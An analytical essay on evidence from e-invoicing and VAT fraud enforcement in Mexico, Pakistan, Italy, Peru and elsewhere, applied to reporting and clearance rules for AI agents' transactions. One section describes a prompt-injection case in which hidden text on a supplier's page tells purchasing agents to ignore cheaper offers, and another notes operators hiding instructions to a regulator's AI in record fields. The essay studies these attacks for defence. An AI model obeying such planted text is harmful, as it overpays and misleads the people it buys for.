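All four methods work poorly against an agent that passes as a person or uses an unregistered account, because nobody on the other side knows to expect a record. The authority would have to look for such agents itself. Chilean tax officials regularly visited shops to check that they kept proper books and gave customers correct receipts. The authority could similarly run an online shop, sell to the agents that turned up, and check whether a record of each sale arrived. Telling agents from people would take some effort, but the authority would need to do it only for a sample. The sample would also let it estimate how many records were missing, which it could not do by comparing the records it already had.

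During an audit, officials could compare a company's bank statements with its records and ask which employee had made each unreported purchase. The prospect of an audit might deter some operators, but probably not for long if few audits followed. In Chile, letters warning firms of possible audits increased VAT payments at first, but the tax authority did not follow up with more audits, and after about 15 months the firms that had received letters were paying no more VAT than the others.

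## False records that pass the checks

An audit can turn up an unreported purchase, but officials have less reason to investigate a record that arrives on time and passes every check, even if the transaction never happened. According to SAT's *Operaciones simuladas (“Factureros”)* (2019), a presentation by Mexico's tax authority, a false invoice looks like any other and is formally valid because it has all the required elements. Only its content is false, and the authority presumes that content is true until it investigates.

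### Buying an invoice for nothing

An invoice mill is a firm that sells invoices for goods or services it never supplied. In SAT's example, a genuine business has sales of 300 and costs of 150. It owes 45 in income tax and 24 in VAT, which are 30 and 16 per cent of the difference. It then buys an invoice for 100 from a mill. Its recorded costs rise to 250, its income tax falls to 15 and its VAT to 8. The business saves 46 in tax, pays the mill a commission of 10 in cash and keeps 36.

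A mill needs little more than a tax registration. Mills typically have no staff or equipment, share an address with other firms, and name owners who have no money or can't be found. They register a broad range of activities so they can invoice for whatever a customer wants. SAT placed 61 per cent of cases in trades that deal in tangible things, mostly wholesale and construction, even though invented services would leave little to inspect. Customers may also fake supporting evidence, such as manuals and training materials.

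The mill owes the state the VAT shown on its invoice. It can disappear without paying, or cancel the debt by buying false invoices itself. *Using Computerized Information to Enforce VAT* (Shah 2023) gives an example from Pakistan with a tax rate of 15 per cent. A manufacturer buys waste paper for 10 million rupees from dealers who cannot give it a VAT invoice because they are not registered. It sells the finished paper for 12.5 million and collects 1,875,000 in VAT. It would owe all of this, but it buys a mill's false invoice for 10 million, deducts 1.5 million and pays only 375,000. The mill offsets its own 1.5 million with an invoice from a second mill, which has bought one from a third. The organisers register the mills in different tax districts because auditors cannot follow the chain beyond their own district. Cross-matching would not expose any of these false sales.

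Some mills sell real invoices to firms that want a deduction. They collect the invoices from sellers whose actual customers, such as consumers, had no use for them (Waseem, 2019, draft of *Overclaimed Refunds, Undeclared Sales, and Invoice Mills*). Pakistani officials call these "flying" invoices. Somebody has paid the VAT on them, so even a check on the payment would find nothing wrong.

### A trader who disappears

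In a missing-trader fraud, a firm vanishes with the VAT it has collected. The European version exploits the rule that a business buying goods from another EU country pays no VAT to the seller. Suppose the goods are phones, the VAT rate is 20 per cent and the amounts are in thousands of euros.

| Sale | Price | VAT charged | Seller's gain | State's receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign supplier sells the phones to an importer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
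| The importer sells them to a wholesaler and vanishes | 95 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| The wholesaler sells them to an exporter | 97 | 19.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The exporter sells them back to the foreign supplier | 100 | 0 | 3 | −19.4 |

The importer sells below cost and still makes 14, because it keeps the 19 it collected in VAT. The wholesaler, who may be honest, deducts that 19 and pays the state 0.4. The exporter charges no VAT on a sale abroad, so the state refunds the 19.4 that the exporter paid the wholesaler in VAT. The state loses 19, which the importer, wholesaler and exporter gain between them. The phones are back where they started and can be sold through the same chain again, which is why this is also called carousel fraud.

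If the importer were Italian, SdI would accept its invoice, which describes a real sale at the real price. The fraud is that the importer plans not to pay the VAT, which is not due until later. Invoice data could still help, because the tax authority could see a new firm's sudden large sales before the exporter gets its refund.

### How common false invoices are

The best estimate of scale comes from Pakistan, which in 2005 cut VAT from 15 per cent to zero for five industries, including textiles and leather. This removed most of the reason to lie, so the extent of earlier lying can be estimated by comparing changes in these firms' reports with changes in other industries. Waseem (2023), in *Overclaimed refunds, undeclared sales, and invoice mills*, estimates that the firms had evaded 31 to 46 per cent of potential revenue. Excessive refund claims accounted for 11 to 23 per cent of potential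 revenue, and about two-fifths of these relied on invoices from mills. Pakistan could not yet cross-match invoices electronically, so these figures don't show how well mills survive in an electronic system.

Between 2014 and June 2019, Mexico's tax authority, SAT, confirmed 8,204 invoice mills, firms that sell false invoices. They had issued 8.8 million electronic invoices, about 1,000 each, for a total of 1.6 trillion pesos. If customers deducted all of them, the state lost about 355 billion pesos, which SAT equates to 1.4 per cent of GDP. Mexico blocked more than 38,000 invoice-selling firms between October 2024 and August 2026, according to unomasuno's *Entre 2024 y 2026 han sido bloqueadas poco más de 38 mil* (2026). This count is not comparable with the earlier count of confirmed mills, because the authority can block a firm on suspicion.

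In Mexico, private companies validate invoices under government permits. El Imparcial's *Una auditoría del SAT detectó vínculos con empresas que simulan operaciones* (2026) reports that the tax authority, SAT, found links between seven of these companies and firms that simulate transactions. The seven together handle 20.53 per cent of the country's invoices, and five have lost their permits. The links do not prove that the companies knowingly passed false invoices, but they suggest a similar risk in letting banks or marketplaces check agents' records.

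India's finance ministry reported that a two-month drive in 2023 found 21,791 tax registrations for businesses that did not exist, and about 240 billion rupees of suspected tax evasion. Many of these businesses may have been too small for compulsory e-invoicing, so the figures are better evidence of weak registration checks than of flaws in the invoice portal.

In Ecuador, firms must list their suppliers to claim deductions. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023), in *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, compared these lists with 811 fake firms that the tax authority had identified. In 2015 more than 7,000 firms, or 4.7 per cent of potential customers, claimed deductions for purchases from at least one of the fake firms. These purchases made up 14 per cent of the customers' deductions on average. Larger firms were more likely to claim such deductions, so the problem is not mainly small traders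 with poor bookkeeping.

### Misreporting moves to whatever nobody checks

Ecuador's tax authority began to verify one figure on companies' tax returns, their revenue, against reports from customers, banks and other outside sources. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than those sources had reported, asking them for corrected returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 11 to 19 per cent of the companies sent one, depending on the year.

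Companies that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the notice included the authority's own figure, and 36 cents when it did not. Across all the notices, they also added 96 cents of costs for every extra dollar of revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by only about 4 cents for each dollar of hidden revenue the authority had found, even when it gave its figure. The companies most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify.

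Some of these costs may have been genuine, since a company that hides sales may also hide purchases to look small. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal doubt that honest corrections explain most of the pattern. Of the companies that received notices, 28 per cent had originally reported no revenue, and more than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000. But only a full audit could establish whether a particular company's costs were real, and the main attraction of cross-checking is that it avoids the expense of full audits.

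Misreporting is also concentrated in transactions that fall just outside a rule. Ecuadorian firms must make payments of $5,000 or more through the financial system, which leaves a trace. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues found that purchases from fake firms clustered just below that amount.

If a regulator checked the amount and counterparty in agents' records against bank data, those fields would probably be accurate. The regulator should expect false entries in the fields it could not check, such as the purpose or the type of action.

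### How tax authorities find false invoices

A single false invoice looks normal, so authorities examine the firm that issued it. SAT's presentation describes a law office whose invoices rose from 53 million pesos in 2017 to 11.2 billion in 2018, when the average for its sector and state was 2.1 million. The office issued 3,639 invoices that year and received three. SAT uses a risk model to look for new firms with rapidly growing sales and for gaps between what a firm invoices and what it declares. It then uses network analysis to look for other firms with the same owners, representatives or address.

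In June 2019 the model flagged 150 suspected mills. SHCP's *Seguimiento de la estrategia contra las Operaciones Simuladas (Factureros)* (2019), a press release from Mexico's finance ministry, says six of them had the premises, staff and business to match their invoices. SAT blocked the other 144 from issuing invoices. One of these proved to SAT the same day that it was a new subsidiary of a multinational group, and SAT lifted the block on the next working day. At least seven of the 150 firms, or nearly 5 per cent, were therefore genuine. This figure covers only firms the model flagged, so it does not measure how many mills the model missed.

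The ministry also claims 100 per cent success because its financial intelligence unit found signs of money laundering in all 144 cases. That total apparently includes the genuine subsidiary, which weakens the claim. The unit then traced 135 people and companies linked to ten of the firms. Including those ten, SAT blocked 92 of 145. The others had no tax discrepancies, had closed, or were homemakers, students or employees with inactive registrations. Some may have lent their names to the fraud, but a link to a mill was clearly weaker evidence than a firm's own invoices.

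Ecuador's tax authority first looked for firms that reported little or no income even though others claimed large purchases from them. It tried to contact these firms, published the names of those it could not find, and let them prove that they existed. This process removed about 7 per cent of the original candidates from the list.

Finding a mill does not recover the lost tax, because mills tend to be gone by the time officials arrive, while their customers are usually real businesses at a known address, SAT observes. Ecuador therefore wrote to more than 1,500 customers telling them to remove the false deductions. Many ignored the letter, but within three months the others had declared an extra $20.6 million in income tax, at almost no cost to the authority. Mexico also puts pressure on customers, and by June 2026 it had restricted the invoicing certificates of 7,000 taxpayers over links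 to invoice sellers, according to Forbes México's *Restringen sellos a 7,000 contribuyentes por vínculo con factureras* (2026).

Rejecting a false credit before the government loses money is better still, since audits in countries like Pakistan may recover as little as 2 per cent of the tax, according to Shah. Pakistan's risk software, CREST, began examining exporters' refund claims in 2008. In July 2013 a change in the law let it reject other firms' credits as soon as those firms filed a return. CREST uses customs and income tax data and checks several steps up the supply chain, so it can reject an invoice because the supplier's own suppliers look suspicious. The firm claiming the credit then has to show that the invoice is genuine.

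Compared with exporters, the newly covered firms cut their claims by half on average. The fall was about 30 per cent among manufacturers and 70 per cent among other firms. About a tenth of the firms stopped claiming credits and reported no sales, which suggests they had existed only to sell invoices. Shah estimates that Pakistan's net VAT revenue rose by at least 10 per cent. Some of the fall in claims may have come from honest firms giving up valid credits because proving them was too much trouble.

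Italy blocked €945 million in false VAT credits between January and November 2019, its first year of compulsory e-invoicing between businesses, according to Politecnico di Milano research reported by VATupdate. That was about 0.9 per cent of the €104.7 billion in payments over the same period. The tax agency presumably found the false credits by analysing invoices that SdI had already accepted. The figure covers only the credits the agency caught, and it comes without an error rate.

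Mexico has since made blocking faster. CEFP's *Reforma al Código Fiscal de la Federación 2026* (2025), a note from the budget office of the lower house of Congress, describes a plan to let SAT suspend a firm's invoicing on the first day of an inspection that may last 24 working days. El Imparcial's *El SAT detectó 289 contribuyentes por presunto uso de facturas falsas* (2026) reports that the reformed law now lets SAT investigate and block suspects within that time. A genuine firm could be unable to invoice for almost five weeks, whereas the subsidiary in 2019 had its block lifted within about a day. A similar rule for agents under clearance would stop all of an operator's reportable transactions while officials investigated.

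### Four agent records that would pass

Suppose an approved supplier uses **prompt injection**, hiding a sentence on its web page that tells any AI agent to ignore cheaper offers. The factory's purchasing agent obeys and pays $40,000 for a pump that competitors sell for $28,000. The record would accurately show a valid mandate, an approved supplier, an amount within the limit and the signature of the maintenance manager, who trusted the agent's recommendation. To discover the manipulation, an investigator would need the pages the agent read, the competing offers and whatever the manager saw before signing. The gateway could store copies of these and include only their hashes in the record. An authority might also notice that many operators had started to overpay the same supplier, but only if the records described the pumps precisely enough to compare prices.

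**Invented trades** between two agents with the same owner would be closer to the work of an invoice mill. One person might own two companies whose agents sell the same package of market data back and forth for $50,000 a time, so that both appear to have large sales when they apply for loans. The two sides' signed records would agree, and the bank would confirm each payment because the money does move. An authority would need to know who owns the companies and to follow the money until it came back. The LEI register can identify a company's parent company, but not an individual who owns two otherwise unrelated companies. Investigators would also want evidence that somebody had used the data. Sham trading is an old fraud, but agents could make it easier by varying the prices and times of thousands of trades so that they looked independent.

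A **harmless label** could hide a harmful action. Suppose an agent sends customers' medical details to a data broker, and the record describes the transfer as "software testing". The authority would see a permitted category, a registered recipient and a hash that reveals nothing about the contents. The operator might have chosen the label to avoid an approval requirement, much as Ecuadorian companies chose "Other Administrative Costs". The gateway could instead assign the category automatically, based on the file's source database, the number of people in the file and the recipient's line of business. But the operator controls the gateway, so inspectors would still have to open a sample of files and compare them with their labels. They could start with operators that put an unusually large share of transactions under vague headings.

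Harm can also come from a **pattern of lawful transactions**. Fifty asset managers might use agents built on the same model, and one morning all fifty agents sell the same bond and its price collapses. Each sale is within its mandate, and each record is accurate. The records would be very useful to a regulator, because no asset manager could see the other 49 sales. The regulator would still need market data and the trades of people and other models, since the agents may have reacted to bad news as any careful investor would. Running the model again on the same information, with and without the news, would help show whether the news led the agents to sell.

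### What AI analysis could add

Computers have scored tax data for years, mostly by comparing numbers. Current AI models can also read documents. A regulator could use one to compare a purchase order with the goods in the record, or to check whether a contract fits the category the operator gave it. AI would be most useful for finding mislabelled actions and patterns across operators, where the regulator may already hold evidence that is too scattered for officials to find.

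AI could do much less where the evidence is missing. No analysis of the pump's record would reveal the hidden sentence on the supplier's page, and no model can tell from a well-made delivery note whether a lorry arrived. Fraudsters can also use AI to write fake manuals and training materials like those SAT describes. These once took some effort to produce, but a model can now write a consistent set in minutes. An operator could also test invented records on its own detection model before sending them, which is a good reason for a regulator to keep its methods secret, as Ecuador's tax authority does. If the regulator's AI reads free text, an operator could hide instructions to it in the purpose field.

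Even an accurate model would raise many false alarms, because most records are true. Suppose an authority receives a million records a day, 1,000 of them false, and its model catches 90 per cent of the false ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the true ones. It would flag 900 false records and 9,990 true ones, so about 11 in 12 alarms would be false. Under clearance, each false alarm would hold up a genuine transaction. Mexico's error rate of about 5 per cent was much lower, probably in part because SAT picked only 150 extreme cases.

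A regulator could likewise block only the most extreme cases and treat the other alarms as leads for inspectors. It should also inspect some records at random, including ones the model passed, to estimate how many false records the model accepts.

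## Whether invoice reporting has reduced tax fraud

Fraud persists in every country that collects invoices electronically, so the case for copying these systems depends on whether they have reduced it. Economists can't observe fraud directly, so they look at the sales and tax that firms declare, gaps between two countries' trade statistics, and what auditors find. Much of their evidence comes from systems that only collect data, and is of little use for judging clearance.

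### Higher declared sales in Peru

Peru began to replace paper invoices with electronic ones in 2014. Firms could build their own system, hire an authorised provider or use the tax authority's free software. All three options sent invoice data to the authority automatically, which is close to real-time reporting. The authority set deadlines for switching in waves, starting with 238 of the largest issuers of invoices, then smaller firms.

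*Digitalization to improve tax compliance* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) uses the waves to compare firms that had reached their deadline with firms that had not. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. This cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a slump. The sample covers more than 53,000 firms, which accounted for over 85 per cent of Peru's domestic VAT.

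In the first year after their deadline, firms reported 7.4 per cent more sales and 5.5 per cent more purchases than they otherwise would have. The effect grew as more of them switched, and by the fourth quarter reported sales were 15 per cent higher. Employment rose by only 1.6 per cent, which suggests that firms were mostly declaring business they had been hiding, although Bellon and colleagues can't fully separate this from real growth. The change came mainly from small and medium firms (annual sales below about $3 million). Their VAT liabilities, the tax on their sales minus the credit on their purchases, rose by 11.6 per cent, while those of large firms showed no clear change. Construction, where evasion had been common, had the largest rise in reported sales, at 24.4 per cent.

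The state did not receive the extra tax at once. Peruvian firms other than exporters can't get cash refunds for unused input credits, so they keep them to set against later tax. About a third of the firms had built up such credits, and many used them to cover their higher liabilities. Bellon and colleagues estimate that total liabilities rose by 6.7 per cent in the first year while total payments fell by 3.1 per cent. Payments should catch up as firms use up their credits, but that could take years because the stock was very large.

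The study excludes the firms that matter most for invoice fraud, those that auditors had caught in fraudulent transactions, because Bellon and colleagues could not separate the effect of e-invoicing from that of the audits. Peru had ordered 4,959 of these firms to switch to e-invoicing in 2015 and another 2,484 in 2017. At most a fifth did so, and a large majority of the firms that auditors caught became inactive. The rise in reported purchases also gives no sign that false invoices became rarer, though a large increase in honest claims could have hidden a decline.

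The main sample also excludes firms that stopped reporting sales. More firms in a wave did so after the authority announced that wave's deadline. Some may have been evaders who expected to be exposed, and others may have been honest firms that could not afford the switch. A firm that kept trading without declaring anything would look the same in the tax data as one that closed.

The data end in 2017, before the authority had started using the invoices to choose which firms to scrutinize, so firms were reacting to what they thought it might do. Bellon and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect once auditors use the invoices. The effect could also fade if firms notice that nothing happens, as the effect of the Chilean tax authority's letters did.

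Ganiko and Santisteban (2025), in *Facturación electrónica en el Perú*, examined smaller firms with annual sales of up to roughly $400,000 and e-invoicing deadlines between 2019 and 2022. These firms' VAT payments rose by 5 to 8 per cent in the year after the deadline, which is better evidence than the earlier study's that the state received more money. The response was stronger among the larger of these firms and more gradual among the smallest, which make up 73 per cent of the firms in the data but pay only 11 per cent of the VAT.

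This estimate also covers only firms that stayed active, in this case from 2016 to 2023. Small firms open and close often. About 1.4 million appeared in the data at some point, compared with 854,000 in an average year. The pandemic also complicates the estimate, because it delayed several deadlines and many firms switched while recovering from it. Comparing them with firms that had not yet switched removes only the part of the recovery that both groups shared.

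### Cross-border fraud in Italy

Italy is the main test of clearance. Heinemann and Stiller (2023), in *Digitalization and Cross-Border Tax Fraud*, used trade statistics to look for its effect on fraud. When a German firm sells phones to an Italian importer, the firm reports an export and the importer should report an import. A missing trader has little reason to declare the import, so this kind of fraud makes other countries' recorded exports to Italy larger than Italy's recorded imports of the same goods.

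Heinemann and Stiller compared recorded exports with the matching imports for each month of 2018 and 2019, by product and for each of the 27 other countries then in the EU. Their comparison group was goods under the reverse charge, a rule that makes a business buyer pay the VAT directly to the state, so the seller never holds the money. For all other goods except fuel, exports were on average about 30 per cent higher than imports in 2018 and about 7 per cent higher in 2019. For reverse-charge goods, the gap was close to zero in both years. After allowing for lasting differences between products and between countries, they estimate that e-invoicing reduced the ratio of exports to imports by about 7 per cent.

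Compared with Greece, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia, which also had high VAT gaps but no such system, Italy's ratio fell by about 18 per cent. Both results suggest that fraud fell, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

The fall in the ratio may also reflect something other than reduced fraud. The ratio fell because Italy's recorded imports rose while recorded exports to Italy did not change. Heinemann and Stiller take this as a sign that honest importers replaced the fraudsters. But more careful paperwork by existing importers would have had the same effect on the statistics without bringing in any tax, and Italy changed its rules on reporting foreign invoices in 2019.

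The calculation converts the ratio into money by assuming that fraudsters had stolen the VAT on the excess exports that disappeared after the reform. If the excess was 5.4 per cent and the VAT rate is 22 per cent, every €100 of exports implies about €1.20 of stolen tax. A later version of the study uses this method to estimate that stolen VAT fell by €2.2–2.6 billion, or about 7 per cent of Italy's VAT gap in 2018.

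The working paper's estimate was only €0.6–1 billion. That figure includes only the exporting countries for which the effect, estimated separately for each country, was statistically significant. Only Greece, Hungary and Slovakia had a significant fall. The estimate for Germany was close to the average for all countries but too imprecise to rule out zero, so the calculation included no reduction for German goods. The low figure is therefore probably too low. Applying one average to all countries produced €3.2–3.4 billion in the same paper. The later version also uses one average but gives more weight to heavily traded products, where the fall was smaller.

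The Italian government attributed about €2 billion of extra revenue to the reform. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of €2.2–2.6 billion for cross-border fraud alone, because the government's figure should include every kind of evasion and therefore be larger. The two figures use different methods and cover different years, so both could be right. Italy also found companies that had taken part in cross-border fraud after the reform, with about €1 billion of fake transactions between late 2019 and 2020.

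The VAT gap gives a cruder check. Heinemann and Stiller quote these estimates from the EU's annual study, with percentages of the VAT that would come in if everyone paid in full:

| Year | Italy's VAT gap | As a share of VAT due | EU average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | €36.9 billion | 26.5% | 13.4% |
| 2017 | €32.6 billion | 23.3% | 12.9% |
| 2018 | €32.4 billion | 22.9% | 11.7% |
| 2019 | €30.1 billion | 21.3% | 10.9% |

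In 2019, the first year of clearance between businesses, the share of VAT that went uncollected in Italy fell by 1.6 percentage points, twice the average fall across the EU. But it had fallen by 3.3 points in 2017, two years before clearance. Uncollected VAT also includes tax lost through bankruptcy and lawful avoidance, so it is a poor measure of any single reform's effect. Later years are even harder to interpret because the pandemic changed what people bought and how they paid.

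### Fewer false purchases and fewer declared sales in Uganda

Since January 2021 Uganda has required businesses to send sales data to the tax authority in real time. In April 2022 the authority tightened the rule for about 5,000 larger firms by requiring them to connect their accounting systems directly to its own. *The panopticon taxman* (Lees, Jouste and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of this stricter enforcement by comparing these firms with a group of other firms, weighted so that the group's past figures follow theirs as closely as possible.

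These firms' reported purchases fell by 43 per cent, and their VAT liabilities rose by nearly 150 per cent. Changes of this size suggest that many firms had been claiming credits for purchases that never took place. In Peru, by contrast, reported purchases had gone up. The two results are compatible if Peruvian firms had mainly been hiding real trade and Ugandan firms had mainly been inventing purchases.

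But the Ugandan firms also reported 39 per cent less in sales. A real slump that large should have shown up in their income tax returns and staff numbers, but neither fell, according to the researchers' summary for the ICTD. The most likely explanation is that firms that could no longer inflate their purchases began leaving sales out of their VAT returns, the reverse of what companies did in Ecuador when the tax authority checked their revenue. Some of the drop could instead come from invoice mills, whose invented sales and purchases would disappear together, but a mill that stopped would normally report less revenue for income tax too.

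The 150 per cent rise also amounted to less money than it sounds. Lees and colleagues report that many firms had large stocks of old credits, and that the average firm in the stricter group still had more credit than tax to pay at the end of the period. About 12,000 firms filed VAT returns for the first time after Uganda introduced the system, but many declared little or nothing.

### Audits in Rwanda and the record of electronic tills

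Rwanda made e-invoicing compulsory in 2013. At first, firms had to buy a machine that recorded each sale and sent the data to the tax authority. From 2017, the authority offered free software that did the same. Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues (2025), in *E-invoicing, tax audits and VAT compliance*, followed 4,897 firms that filed VAT returns every year from 2012 to 2019. They compared firms that adopted the system with firms of similar risk that never did, and audited firms with firms of similar risk that were never audited. The table gives the estimated increase in a firm's yearly VAT bill, compared with a firm that had neither e-invoicing nor an audit.

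| | Without e-invoicing | With e-invoicing |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | $5,700 |
| Audit | $6,700 | $39,100 |

E-invoicing alone added little to a firm's later tax bill, and the $6,700 increase after an audit alone could be due to chance. Auditing a firm that used e-invoicing raised its later bill by about $33,400. After the audit, these firms declared more VAT on their sales and claimed less in input credits. Audited firms without e-invoicing also declared more on their sales, but their claims did not fall, so the gain from combining audits with e-invoicing came from lower credit claims. Rwanda's tax authority received the sales data but did not use it to fill in firms' returns, so a firm could still inflate its purchases. An auditor with the data could catch this, and the firm then had reason to expect the next auditor would too.

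The extra effect of combining the two is only just distinguishable from chance. The authority also chose whom to audit, and matching firms by risk score can't remove differences that the score misses. The sample is a stable 15 per cent of firms. Auditors found that firms had left out 28 per cent of their true taxable sales on average, and the share was almost the same with e-invoicing (28.2 per cent) as without it (28.9 per cent). Firms with e-invoicing may have declared more than they used to, but those the authority audited still left out a large share of their sales.

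Tills have a mixed record elsewhere in Africa. Waseem cites a study that found a 48 per cent rise in VAT revenue after Ethiopia introduced sales registration machines. Kotsogiannis and colleagues note that the Ethiopian firms also reported higher costs, which offset some of the gain. Kenya was the first country in East Africa to adopt tills, in 2005, but saw no lasting increase in VAT attributable to them, because many businesses bypassed the machines. Tanzania's 2010 scheme was also disappointing. For Rwanda's first machines, Waseem gives a 5.4 per cent rise in revenue, while Kotsogiannis and colleagues quote 6.5 per cent. Rwanda's tax authority called the result disappointing.

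Waseem blames much of this on weak follow-up, because officials rarely compared the till data with tax returns or punished shops that issued no receipt. A field experiment in Tanzania supports that view. Surprise inspections raised recorded daily sales by about 2 per cent and the number of receipts by 4 per cent, mostly among larger firms. An information campaign without inspections had no effect.

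### The evidence by type of system

The best evidence on slower reporting comes from Pakistan, where firms must submit details of every sale and purchase once a month. Waseem cites an estimate that VAT payments rose by nearly 30 per cent after this rule came in. The rise was larger than in Peru, where the tax authority received each invoice automatically, but the two are hard to compare because Pakistan may have had more evasion to remove.

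A study of several countries, summarised by VATupdate, used the same kind of trade gap as the Italian research. The gap was 4.6 per cent smaller where the authority monitored e-invoices promptly, 2.5 per cent smaller where countries exchanged information, and 5.2 per cent smaller with both. The separate effects add up to 7.1 per cent, so the two measures apparently catch some of the same fraud. Clearance and real-time reporting both give an authority prompt data, so the 4.6 per cent can't be credited to one rather than the other.

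| Place | Type of system | Comparison | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, larger firms | Real-time reporting | Firms with later deadlines | Reported sales up 7.4%; total payments down 3.1% in the first year |
| Peru, smaller firms | Real-time reporting | Firms with later deadlines | VAT payments up 5–8% |
| Italy | Clearance | Reverse-charge goods; four other EU countries | Cross-border fraud down €2.2–2.6 billion |
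| Uganda | Real-time reporting, stricter for some firms | Weighted group of other firms | VAT liabilities up nearly 150%; reported sales down 39% |
| Rwanda | Tills, later software | Similar firms without the system or an audit | Yearly VAT bill up $5,700 alone; $39,100 with an audit |
| Ethiopia | Tills | Estimate cited by Waseem | VAT revenue up 48% |
| Pakistan | Monthly reporting | Estimate cited by Waseem | VAT payments up nearly 30% |
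| Several countries | Timely monitoring of e-invoices | Difference-in-differences on trade data | Trade gap 4.6% smaller |

### Whether approval in advance adds anything

None of these studies compares clearance with equally prompt reporting. The Italian one comes closest to testing approval, but Italy changed several things at once in 2019. Firms had previously reported invoice data quarterly or twice a year. After the reform, they had to send each invoice through SdI, and buyers lost the input credit for any invoice sent another way. The fall in fraud could have come from faster data, the rule on credits, approval, or all three.

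Heinemann and Stiller suggest that timely control and approval by the authority make the Italian system effective. It is doubtful that approval contributes much, because a missing trader's invoice passes SdI's first checks. Analysts who study the data afterwards are more likely to catch such a trader, and real-time reporting without approval would alert them just as soon. The rule on credits doesn't depend on approval either, since a law could refuse the credit for any invoice the seller had not reported.

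Clearance, unlike reporting, lets an authority stop a firm from issuing valid invoices. Mexico uses this power against suspected invoice mills. In principle, this could stop a fraud before more buyers claim credits. Ganiko and Santisteban cite estimates that digital invoicing raised Mexico's tax revenue by between 2 and 7 per cent. These estimates are no higher than the gain among small Peruvian firms, and they do not isolate the effect of blocking firms.

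The best evidence for stopping fraud in advance comes from Pakistan, where the tax authority's CREST software rejected suspicious credits and the newly covered firms then halved their claims. The authority withheld money when firms claimed it, which is a later step than approving invoices. The equivalent for agents would be to hold back a suspicious payment after analysing an operator's earlier records. Checking the format of every record would be a much weaker measure.

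The tax evidence supports prompt reporting, particularly when auditors use the data, but it does not show that requiring approval reduces fraud further. An authority could settle the question by requiring a random half of firms to get invoices approved before issuing them and the rest to report them immediately, with the same data, penalties and rules on credits for both groups. Until one does, the case for requiring advance approval of agents' transactions has to rest on how hard an action is to undo.

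### A yardstick for a pilot with agents

All these studies measure success in some way, usually by the tax that firms declare. A firm that declares more sales owes more tax, so a rise in declared sales is a gain in itself. A rise in the number of agents' records would show only that operators report more, not whether agents make fewer mistaken purchases, such as paying for the wrong pump. There is also no official total of the harm agents do, so no one could calculate an equivalent of the tax gap.

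The Italian method would carry over in part. A regulator could measure missing records by comparing banks' lists of payments with the records it had received, as Heinemann and Stiller compared exports with imports. Rwanda's audits are a better model for measuring harm, because the auditors looked for the true figure and calculated what share of it firms had left out. But they chose risky firms, so their 28 per cent does not describe the average firm, and a pilot would need a random sample.

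A pilot could use an uncorrected error rate:

uncorrected error rate = value of faulty payments that nobody corrected within 30 days ÷ value of all payments in the sample.

A payment would count as faulty if it broke the agent's mandate or bought something materially different from what the operator asked for. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 payments worth $10 million and find faulty ones worth $400,000, of which the operators had already recovered $150,000. The rate is then the remaining $250,000 divided by $10 million, or 2.5 per cent. Clearance could lower it by preventing faulty payments, and real-time reporting could lower it by getting them corrected sooner, so the same measure would suit both.

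The sample should come from the banks' lists of all the operator's payments, including those supposedly made by employees. If it came from the reported records, an operator could improve its rate by not reporting its worst transactions. Firms in Uganda moved their evasion from purchases to sales, and operators might similarly move risky payments below the reporting threshold or to an employee's login. A sample of all payments would cover both.

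The regulator could then randomly assign operators to keep logs as usual, report each transaction at once, or wait for approval. Reviewers would compare each payment with the mandate, the order and the goods that arrived, without knowing which group the operator was in. Rwanda's results suggest inspecting half of the operators in each group during the pilot, since reporting may do little unless somebody acts on it. The regulator should also keep counting operators that drop out, because if careless operators left the approval group, the rate of mismatched payments among the rest would fall even if approval had prevented nothing. The pilot should run for well over a year, given how long the effect of Chile's letters took to disappear.

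A clear answer would require many reviews. If 2 per cent of payments were faulty and approval halved that, reviewers would need about 2,300 payments from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only one payment in a thousand was faulty without approval, they would need about 47,000 from each group. Both numbers would be higher because payments by the same operator tend to resemble one another. A regulator could get by with fewer reviews if it sampled large and irreversible payments more heavily and corrected for this in the calculation. It could also plant test cases, such as a supplier's page with a hidden instruction to the agent, and count how many of the resulting payments went uncorrected. This would test how well each arrangement handles a known problem, but not how often the problem occurs in real trade.

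The rate would need adapting for actions without a payment. For transfers of personal data, reviewers could sample the recipients' files and count the people whose data should not have been sent. Recipients can't give back what they have already copied, so deleting the file within 30 days would not count as a full correction. The rate would also miss harm from the combined effect of many individually sound transactions, such as the fifty agents' sales of the same bond. A securities pilot would need its own measure, such as how far prices move and then recover when agents built on one model all trade in the same direction.

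## What reporting costs businesses and authorities

Even if a pilot showed that reporting prevents harm, the benefit would have to exceed the cost. Businesses pay to set up a reporting system, run it and correct errors, and the authority pays for its part of the system. For tax reporting, estimates of the cost to a business range from about €150 a year for a very small Czech firm to more than its VAT bill for a very small Pakistani one.

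### Set-up and running costs for businesses

*VAT in the Digital Age* (Luchetta, Giannotti and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Commission, collected cost estimates from companies, tax advisers and software providers. The figures below are yearly costs per company, with set-up costs spread over several years.

| Type of reporting | Micro and small firms | Medium and large firms |
|---|---|---|
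| Periodic list of invoices (Czechia) | €150–450 | €760–1,950 |
| Files from the accounting system (Poland, Portugal) | €230–870 | €1,350–2,470 |
| Real-time reporting (Hungary) | €580–2,510 | €1,350–4,870 |
| Near-real-time reporting (Spain) | Mostly exempt | €4,710–20,980 |

A large Czech company pays about 13 times as much for reporting as a micro firm, but its sales are usually hundreds of times higher. Much of the cost is fixed, because connecting an accounting system takes similar work whether it handles ten invoices or ten thousand. Large Portuguese companies can choose to send their data in real time, which costs them about €6,680 a year, including €6,200 for set-up.

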